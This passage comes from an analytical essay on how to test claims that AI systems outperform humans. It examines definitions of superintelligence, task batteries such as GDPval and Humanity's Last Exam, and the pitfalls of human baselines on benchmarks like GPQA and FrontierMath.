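where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

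An agent therefore does well by coping with many simple environments. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would rank below a very basic program that records which actions earned rewards. This is because Deep Blue excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment, and is useless in nearly all the others.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggest instead testing agents in a large random sample of environments, using a computable complexity measure that also counts running time. The earlier C-Test used such a measure to grade letter series like "a, d, g, j", and researchers have given the test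 to people.

Υ is a single-person comparison with mathematically chosen weights, even when it is used to compare a system with every human. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They thought humans might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. To find out, a tester would have to put people and the system through the same sample of environments. Even if the system clearly won, specialists could still beat it in complex environments, because those count for so little in the total score.

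The weights are also open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. They justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Without it, there would be no special reason to use the definition to rank all agents on one scale.

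### What would settle the other definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as being "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes the definition from a survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. To test whether an AI meets this definition, somebody would have to list the fields, find the best people in each, and decide how much smarter counts as "much" and how many exceptions "practically" allows. Wisdom may be the hardest field to include, because judges would first have to agree on what a wise answer is.

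Bostrom used a lower bar in a survey of researchers that he ran with Vincent Müller. Their questionnaire, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked how likely AI was to surpass any human in most professions within two years, or within thirty. A tester could use ordinary samples of workers to check the first standard, but would need the best person in each profession to check the second.

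Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by performance and generality. Level 2 starts at the median of skilled adults, level 3 at the 90th percentile and level 4 at the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, at level 5 for that one task. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks better than any human.

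To apply the top level, a tester needs the best human score on each task. A sample of people won't supply it, and Burnell and colleagues note that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. The tester also needs to know what share of tasks the system must win. Morris and colleagues say only that it is probably a very high percentage but not 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the framework because it allows only "narrow" and "general" systems. They propose five levels of generality, which would let a tester report how broad a system's lead is.

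Genewein and colleagues give an unusually concrete standard for the collective comparison. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must be roughly ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, each task would take 200,000 person-years, so nobody will run the test. A tester could instead check whether the system solves problems on which a whole research field made little progress in a decade. A field's past failure is weaker evidence than a direct contest, though, because few fields put all their experts on one problem.

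Genewein and colleagues also consider a standard that is easier to test, under which a system counts as superintelligent if it does no better with help from a large group of people than it does alone. They prefer their main definition because this one could be much harder to meet. But a laboratory could run a small version of the test in weeks by giving the same problems to the system alone and to the system working with experts. If the experts improve the results, people can still contribute something the system lacks.

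The research organisation AI Impacts used another definition in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Evidence that machines meet this definition would have to include their costs and the workers' wages, and cover physical work. But the definition doesn't specify whether the machine must beat the best worker or a typical one.

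The same survey, from 2023, shows how much wording can matter. Researchers who were asked about every task gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance by 2047. When a separate group was asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the second date should not be later. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. They suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they considered occupations, or that naming specific jobs first may have changed their expectations. The warning about wording applies to any survey about AI surpassing humans.

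In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, used a definition of AGI that requires AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is one of the more practical definitions to test, because a tester could estimate that percentile from a few hundred randomly chosen professionals per occupation. But a system could meet it while 20,000 people in an occupation of 200,000 were still better than the system.

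| Definition | Human side | Tasks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | anyone a tester can score | all computable environments | single-person |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | the best brains | practically every field | best-at-each-task, with exceptions |
| Level 5 general AI | 100% of humans | a wide range, non-physical | best-at-each-task, with exceptions |
| ASI as more than a research field | tens of thousands of experts together | virtually all | collective, with exceptions |
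| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | human workers | every task | best-at-each-task, if it includes the best workers |
| 90th-percentile professional | 90th percentile | every mainly non-physical occupation | none of the three |

### Whether the question is ill-posed

Cho's objection to asking which mind is smarter also applies to comparisons between people. Ruth is better than Lena at task 1, and Lena is better than Ruth at task 3, so neither is smarter until somebody decides how much each task counts. On this view, a machine can't be smarter than all people if people can't be ranked in a single order.

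Aguilera Briones adds that more evidence may never end the dispute. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term that both describes and praises something, so that competent people keep disagreeing about where it applies. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or the efficiency of learning, and remained undecided under an economic definition. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts need independent checking. The general point hardly depends on them, because definitions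 that measure different things will often give different results for the same system.

The best reply is to drop the word "intelligence" from the claim. "On these tasks, under these conditions, no person did better than the system" is true or false however intelligence is defined. The claim also doesn't require ranking everybody. A *partial order*, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, is enough. Ruth and Lena are such a pair, but a system that scored 96, 96 and 91 would still be ahead of all three people. For a single-person comparison, the tester still needs weights, but she can report the range of weights over which the result holds.

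This reply keeps the claim testable but doesn't support the headline, since a system that wins on the stated tasks has been shown to be better only at those. The tasks also have to be well chosen, because a precise criterion can still be a poor one. Kahn cites press reports that a 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check whether a system had earned that much, but the result would reveal very little about what the system does better than people.

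## Choosing the tasks

Testing a claim about all tasks requires a *task battery*, a collection of tests meant to cover general ability. No complete list of tasks exists, so testers have drawn on theories of the human mind, people's jobs, questions that existing models got wrong, and submissions from volunteers. Some testers also look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, as in the ARC-AGI tests. Each method leaves out some kinds of task.

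### Tasks from a theory of the mind

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed ten faculties that research in psychology and neuroscience suggests are important for intelligent behaviour. Eight of them are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
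- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The protocol has three stages. Testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and then draw a profile showing what share of those adults the system outperforms at each faculty. If a system beat 95% of people at reasoning and 30% at social cognition, the profile would show both figures, while an average would hide the difference.

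Burnell and colleagues set five conditions for the tasks. Each task should target a particular ability, so that a failure has a clear cause. Testers should keep the tasks private and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results. The difficulty should range from easy to the limits of what people can do. The format should also vary, because a quirk in one format can raise or lower a score.

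It is difficult to test one ability alone when a system has tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. But if testers remove the search tool, they are testing a system that nobody uses.

The framework is also still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they added executive functions to that list, which meant that half of the ten faculties lacked adequate tests, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five. A battery built from existing benchmarks would include many tests of knowledge and problem solving and very few of social cognition.

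A battery of this kind also assumes that a system that does well on each faculty can do real work that combines them. A system could do well on separate tests of planning, memory and social understanding and still be unable to run a school. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and they recommend testing systems on actual work as well.

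### Tasks from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from actual work. It covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within them, the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Half of the tasks take an expert four hours or less, but the longest takes 605 hours.

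For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best of the seven models tested in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding wasn't perfect, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

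Each system was compared with one experienced professional at a time, so even winning every comparison would not have shown that it was better than the best person in the occupation.

GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, private data, a company's own software or talking to other people. It also gives the model all the context it needs upfront. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where in the files to find certain data. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Professionals would probably do somewhat worse with vaguer requests too, but much of their job is finding out what a client or manager wants.

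Choosing occupations by total wages creates another bias. It excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. It also excludes small occupations, however skilled, because a few thousand people can't earn enough in total. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of AI's economic effects, but a claim that AI outperforms every human has to cover rare skills such as violin making.

GDPval covers only part of the work even in the occupations it includes. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. A system could therefore win every GDPval task for an occupation and still be unable to do up to 40% of the job.

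### Tasks that models fail

Nearly 1,000 contributors, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The questions come from more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before anyone could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, from which human reviewers chose the final set. Choosing questions because particular systems fail them is called *adversarial selection*.

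This procedure guarantees low scores at launch. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, and they scored above zero largely because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", but also say the scores highlight a significant gap between the models and human experts. The scores alone can't establish this gap, because the organisers had removed most of the questions that the models could answer, and the paper reports no score for people.

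The effect can be strong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions. Models A and B can both answer 500 of them, only A can answer another 100, only B can answer a different 100, and neither can answer the remaining 300. Each model therefore scores 60%.

The organisers now use A as the filter and discard the 600 questions it can answer. A scores 0% on the remaining 400, while B can answer 100 of them and scores 25%. The two models are still equally good, and if the organisers had filtered with B instead, A would have scored 25% and B 0%.

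The filter distorts a comparison with people even more. Suppose an expert can also answer 60% of the original questions, and which ones she knows is unrelated to which ones A knows. She'll get about 60% of the filtered questions right, while A gets none. In practice the gap would be smaller, because people and models find some of the same questions hard, but the test would still make people look better than a model of equal ability.

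Adversarial selection also makes progress look faster. Suppose A's successor can answer everything that A could, plus 200 of the 400 questions that A failed. The score rises from 60% to 80% on the original set, but from 0% to 50% on the filtered set.

The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam show some signs of this effect but can't prove it. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not one of the filter models, scored 13.4%, well above o1. But o3-mini took only the questions without images, and it may also have been the better model. Grok 2 wasn't a filter model either, yet it scored only 3.0%.

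Ten months after the exam's launch, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools, more than four times o1's score. Models had clearly improved, but the gain would probably have been smaller on unfiltered expert questions. The exam includes only questions that the models of 2024 couldn't answer, so a score on it doesn't measure what share of expert knowledge a model has.

The exam's result also depends heavily on how the model is compared with people. In a best-at-each-task comparison, each question would go to whoever knows most about it, often its author, and people would score near the maximum. A single-person comparison would require a hummingbird specialist to also answer questions about Biblical Hebrew and graph theory, so a model could easily outscore anyone alive.

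### Wrong answers in the exam

As with ImageNet-Hard, selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 980. The filter removes 784 sound questions and keeps 196, along with all 20 faulty ones, since a correct answer to those doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 9%.

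Human review could have caught many of these, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the launch, they paid people to report errors and recruited students to work through samples of the questions. In their last general audit, of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the published answers, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

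In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers per question and letting the question's author reply. They found disagreement on about 18%. When they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, the figure rose to 25%. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful.

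In a larger audit in February 2026, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts check all 2,500 questions, with AI models as a further check. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were therefore revised or marked uncertain, but not always because the answer was wrong. Some revisions corrected an ambiguous question, and some questions are uncertain because the reviewers lacked the necessary expertise.

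Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the original and corrected versions. On average, the models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, a gain about as large as o1's entire score at launch. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points.

Some of that gain could be circular. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops AI models, compared the models' answers with the key to help find faulty questions. Experts made the final decisions, but if they ever accepted a wrong answer because a model gave it confidently, the correction would raise scores without making the test more accurate. Even so, some of the models' apparent failures on the original exam were correct answers that the key marked as wrong.

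### Tasks from an open call

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, aimed for breadth by collecting many tasks. Its organisers invited researchers to contribute, and the collection published in 2022 had 204 tasks, written by about 450 people at 132 institutions. The topics included linguistics, mathematics, child development, physics and social bias.

An open call for tasks avoids depending on one theory of the mind or on wage statistics. But contributors send what interests them and what they can easily write down and score. If thirty people send word puzzles and one sends a negotiation task, a simple average gives word puzzles thirty times the weight of negotiation. Collecting more tasks doesn't correct this, because the next hundred volunteers will probably have similar interests.

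BIG-bench also used a mild form of adversarial selection, since it focused on tasks that people believed were beyond the language models of the time. Relying on contributors' guesses was a looser filter than the one used for Humanity's Last Exam. Because the tasks were public, a company could accidentally train on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### What no battery covers

A tester can check a battery's coverage against a list that someone else made for another purpose. Patwardhan and colleagues used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to check the 220 GDPval tasks that experts had graded. Those tasks covered 25 of 35 skills (71%) and 26 of 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 specific job tasks (14%). The same battery can look broad or narrow depending on how finely the list divides the work, so a tester should report coverage at the finest division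 available.

O*NET describes only jobs, so the tester also has to look for abilities that a list of job tasks might miss or that no battery tests well. At least three such abilities are missing from all four batteries.

GDPval doesn't test whether a model can run a two-year project, in which early decisions limit later ones and the goal may change. Its longest task would take a person about 15 weeks of full-time work, but the model gets a complete request and hands in one finished product. Length seems to matter, since models did best against professionals on GDPval tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as the tasks got longer.

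Physical skill is also missing. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot in their category "generation", but their framework doesn't yet come with tests for it. GDPval excludes manual work, and Humanity's Last Exam and BIG-bench have no tasks that require a body.

Judgement without quick feedback may be the hardest ability to test. Someone who decides which research programme to fund may not learn for ten years whether the decision was good. Humanity's Last Exam accepts only questions with a known answer. GDPval's experts grade work before anyone has used it, so they may reward a plan that reads well but would fail in practice. A tester could use past decisions whose results are known, but the model's training data may include those results.

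These gaps weaken a claim about all tasks more than their number suggests. Even a perfect record on tasks drawn at random from the pool tells us nothing about tasks outside it, and testers left these out because they were slow, expensive or hard to grade. Developers also have the least training data for such tasks and the fewest ways to check a system's work on them, so a system is probably weaker at them than at the tasks in the battery.

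A perfect score on all four batteries would therefore support a claim only about tasks that are done on a computer, come with complete instructions, and produce results someone can judge soon afterwards.

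## Measuring people on the same tasks

Published human scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, range from 34% to 81.3%, depending on who answered and which questions the testers counted. A model that scores 70% beats the lower figure but not the higher one. Testers can avoid some of this confusion by measuring people more carefully, but they still have to choose which people to measure.

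### Finding the people

The tester first has to define the group that the human score represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It repeats a complaint by K. Wei and colleagues that some reports claim a model scores "above human average" without clearly defining the level of expertise behind that average. This usually favours the model, because readers tend to assume that the people tested were competent, when they may have been whoever was available.

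Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. That sample is sensible for a claim about ordinary educated adults, but it is far too low a standard for testing whether AI outperforms every human.

The next step is to recruit participants, which is quick and cheap on crowd platforms. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect legal limits when they collect data from websites, recruited 180 Americans through the platform Prolific for $2,160, or $12 each including fees. But some online workers now paste their questions into a chatbot, which moves the human score closer to the AI's. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of how individuals make decisions, used a platform that screens for AI-generated responses. It also added attention checks and filters for response time and for participants who left the browser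 window.

Experts need a different kind of screening. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that could be misused, recruiters checked biologists' résumés. Each biologist needed a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. A doctorate in the wrong subject helps very little, and testing biologists on chemistry would underestimate what people can do. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, therefore matched each expert to questions in the same subfield.

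Matching can also go too far in people's favour. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to get a human score for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About forty people took part, in eight teams. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the organisers chose problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants' fields, to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. They acknowledge that this gave people some advantage.

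### Training and pay

Too little training lowers the human score, as it probably did on GLUE. To avoid this, *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, used unusually extensive preparation. It paid 24 researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting the task.

Training can also screen out weaker workers, though. Declerck and colleagues report that for six of the SuperGLUE tasks, only workers who performed at or above the median in the training round could go on to the main test. The published "human" score on those tasks therefore reflects roughly the better half of the workers, which makes the machines' lead more impressive than the label suggests.

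Pay affects effort, and SuperGLUE's hourly rates varied more than sixfold between tasks. Hourly pay also doesn't reward better performance. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which compares people and AI agents in games that mix cooperation and competition, lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation. ABC-Bench paid $200 per finished task, with a five-hour limit, which rewarded stopping early. An expert who stopped after two hours earned $100 an hour, while one who spent three more hours checking the work earned $40 an hour.

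Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams and $150 to the other participants. The ranking depended on points, with two for an advanced problem, one for a general problem and an extra point for each field in which a team solved anything. The comparison with the model instead counted problems solved, so a team that tried to maximize its points may have solved fewer problems than it could have.

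### The same conditions

Giving people and models the same instructions is the easy part of matching their tasks. *GAIN* (2026), which tests when a decision-maker should depart from a rule, gave its workers the same text as the models, except that the workers pressed a button instead of writing their answer in a computer format. SciPredict's experts answered each question twice, first without background material and then with it, because the models did the same.

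Fair rules about tools are harder to set, and they may include letting people use AI. TasteVal gave both sides the same computing budget, the same time and the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code. People could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which were the skills being tested. This rule isolates those skills better than a ban on all AI, because slow programmers would have lost under a ban for their coding speed. A ban also has to be enforced. ABC-Bench's recruiters told experts not to use AI, then checked screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with answers from AI models.

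A short time limit usually favours the AI. The human teams tested on FrontierMath had four and a half hours for 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey afterwards reported spending about 40 minutes on their favourite. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time.

People and systems should also answer the same items, which they did not on most of SuperGLUE. Testing people on a random sample of the items makes their score less precise, but a sample that is unusually easy or hard raises or lowers it. *EgoIntent* (2026), a test of understanding people's actions in first-person video, had three experts judge 320 of its 3,014 clips. It balanced those clips across 15 kinds of scene and warns against treating them as a random sample. A tester can solve this problem without running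 new tests by also reporting the system's score on the clips that the people judged.

### Drop-outs, margins of error and raw data

Some people give up, and the tester has to decide in advance how to count them. Suppose sixty adults start the railway timetable test and ten quit. If the fifty who finish average 7 points, the human score is 7 when the drop-outs are excluded and 5.8 when they count as zero. Excluding them inflates the human score if the weakest are the most likely to quit, so a report should give both figures.

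Failed attempts raise the same difficulty when testers measure time. In *Think Fast* (2026), people made 733 attempts at various problems, and only the 495 successful ones counted towards the human times. On a hard problem, those times come from the people who could solve it, so they probably understate how long a typical participant would take.

The human score also needs a margin of error, which depends on the number of people as well as the number of items. EgoIntent's three experts gave 960 judgements between them. That is plenty to estimate how those three do on such clips, but three people are too few to estimate reliably how other experts would do. In the FrontierMath contest, o4-mini solved 5 of 23 problems, or 22%, and the average team solved 19%. With so few problems, a 95% interval for the model's score alone runs from about 7% to 44%, so the three-point gap isn't enough to rank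 them. Epoch AI itself calls the two roughly equal.

Finally, the tester should publish every person's answers, with names removed. Declerck and colleagues recommend this so that others can recalculate the human score by a different rule and find the best and worst participants. In SuperGLUE, the human score is a majority vote on most tasks but an average of individual scores on the task about word meanings, where a vote might well have given a higher score. Small omissions in the records can also limit later checks. Think Fast can report 31 records of participation but not how many people took part, because its two sources of data used different labels for participants.

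### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original human results. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

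The outsiders scored about half as much as the experts despite having full web access and plenty of time, so for these questions the choice of people mattered far more than the tools. Yet a report could truthfully describe either group as "skilled humans with advanced training".

Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of test results, the expert validators answered these questions correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. The selection was meant to remove faulty and easy questions, but it also makes the old human scores unusable for the subset. As with the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, selecting questions that a group failed lowers that group's scores, and here the selection also raises the scores of the experts who answered correctly.

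OpenAI dealt with this by recruiting a new group of experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its model o1. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a Nature article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question.

Whether o1 had beaten the experts became a practical question on a forecasting site, in the comments on *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*. One commenter pointed out that GPQA's creators had reported 81.3% for experts on Diamond, which o1 had not reached. The commenter argued that the selection of questions made this figure only an upper bound, and that the 69.7% from OpenAI's new experts was the fair comparison. That is mostly right. (Under a strict version of the selection rule the original experts would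 have scored 100%, so there must have been exceptions.)

In the table, "ahead" means the model's score on Diamond is higher than the human figure. GPT-4's score dates from GPQA's release in 2023. The score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes from *GPQA* by LLM Reference, an aggregator that credits it to an Epoch AI test from October 2026.

| Human figure | Score | GPT-4, 39% | o1, 77.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, 96.4% |
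|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with the web, all questions | 34% | ahead | ahead | ahead |
| Experts, all questions | 65% | behind | ahead | ahead |
| OpenAI's PhD experts, Diamond | 69.7% | behind | ahead | ahead |
| Experts, flawed questions discounted | 74% | behind | ahead | ahead |
| Original experts, Diamond | 81.3% | behind | behind | ahead |

A writer could therefore claim that GPT-4 was already "better than skilled humans with internet access" in 2023, or that o1 was still "below expert level" in 2024, depending on which row they chose for comparison. The three rows for the full set aren't strictly comparable with the models' scores, which is another reason to test people and systems on the same questions.

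Even o1's 7.6-point lead over OpenAI's experts was less certain than it looked. If each question had one expert answer and the two scores were independent, the margin of error would be almost nine points either way. Comparing the scores question by question would probably narrow it. The lead came from physics, where o1 scored 92.8%, against 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores for each subject, no one can tell whether o1 beat the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

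The harness can also change whether a model scores above the experts. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page from a British government collection of AI tests, reports 65.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while Vals AI measured 86.6% for a model of the same name. OpenAI's experts scored 69.7%, which is above the first result and far below the second. The British page also attributes the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper, although it came from OpenAI's later experiment, so anyone relying on the page would look for the recruitment details in the wrong place.

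By autumn 2026 the leading models scored well above every row in the table, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. But no row gives the score of the best individual, or of a group that divided up the questions by specialty. Because experts had to answer a question correctly for it to enter Diamond, a score that counted a question as solved when any expert got it right would be close to 100%, so no model could show on these questions that it was better than the best expert at each of them.

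### Average, expert, majority or best

Suppose three experts, two non-experts and an AI system answer the same ten multiple-choice questions. In the table, 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida (expert) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Jon (expert) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
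| Kim (expert) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Lou | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Max | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| System | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The system scores 7, which beats the average person's 5 and the average expert's 6.3. It loses to Ida, the best individual, who scores 8, and to a majority vote of the three experts, which scores 9 because at least two of them know the answer to each question except Q7. Only Kim, the weakest expert, knows the answer to Q7, so at least one expert is right on each of the ten questions.

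A majority vote helps only if people make different mistakes and enough of the voters are competent. If Lou and Max also vote and an answer needs three votes out of five, the group gets only 5 right and loses to the system. Someone reporting this test could therefore accurately write either that the system beat a panel of five or that it lost to a panel of three.

Which figure to use depends on the claim. An employer checking whether a system matches a typical specialist should use the average expert. The single-person comparison uses the best individual, and the best-at-each-task comparison uses the best answer on each item. The collective comparison can start with a majority vote, which is one simple way to combine people's answers, although Kim might persuade the others if the group could discuss Q7.

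Human baselines that use the highest of several scores are biased upward, because picking the highest score also picks good luck. TasteVal uses the best of at least two expert attempts at each task, which favours people unless the system also gets to keep its best attempt. In the FrontierMath contest, the eight teams together solved 35% of the problems, counting any problem that at least one team solved. This was well above o4-mini's 22%, but the model had only one attempt at each problem. The teams' average of 19% probably understates what people can do, since no team had experts in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI concluded that a fair human figure for the contest was between the two, at around 20 to 30%.

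Epoch AI then tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark by adjusting for the contest's unusual mix of difficulty. That raised the average to about 30% and the any-team figure to 52%. Few evaluators check their adjustment on a case where they know the answer. Epoch AI's adjustment failed that check, because it would put o4-mini at about 37%, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%.

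### What the reporting standards require

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scored 24 existing ones against them. Four of the criteria concern the human performance level, the score for random guessing, the lowest and highest values of the scoring scale, and the reasons for choosing the scoring measure. They also expect developers to report statistical significance, and found that most did not. As worded, the human criterion requires only that a figure be reported, so the average score of a few tired volunteers might satisfy it.

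STREAM asks for more detail. A report that uses a human baseline should

- describe the people and how the testers recruited them
- give statistics for their performance and explain any differences from the AI's test
- describe how the testers got people to perform, which would include instructions, time and incentives.

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues drew up the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. They stress that it covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could meet all three requirements with a poor sample, but readers could then see that it was poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' reports from spring 2025 with the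 standard and found noticeable gaps.

### When good baselines cost too much

Evaluators often reply that they can't afford all this for hard tasks, and the costs are indeed high. If 100 tasks each take a month and three experts at $100 an hour attempt each one, the human side costs about $4.8 million. By contrast, ScrapeBench's 180 participants cost less in total than two days of one expert's time at $150 an hour.

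Most evaluators therefore collect less human data. Some test people on a sample of the items, as EgoIntent did, or compare the system with a single professional per task, as GDPval did. Others borrow figures from earlier research. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, computed 24 of its 31 human baselines from data that the original researchers had released, and took three more from published statistics. Borrowing avoids new testing but breaks the rule about identical items. On CogArena's picture-recognition task, the new images are probably easier than the original photographs, so people tested on them would probably beat the borrowed score, and the agents look better than they should.

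Testers can reuse a human score for every later model as long as the items stay the same, which weakens the objection about cost. They also need to recruit expensive experts only for tasks where the system is ahead. If three moderately good experts reliably beat the system at a task, they have already disproved the claim that it outperforms everyone there.

### Testing people and AI together

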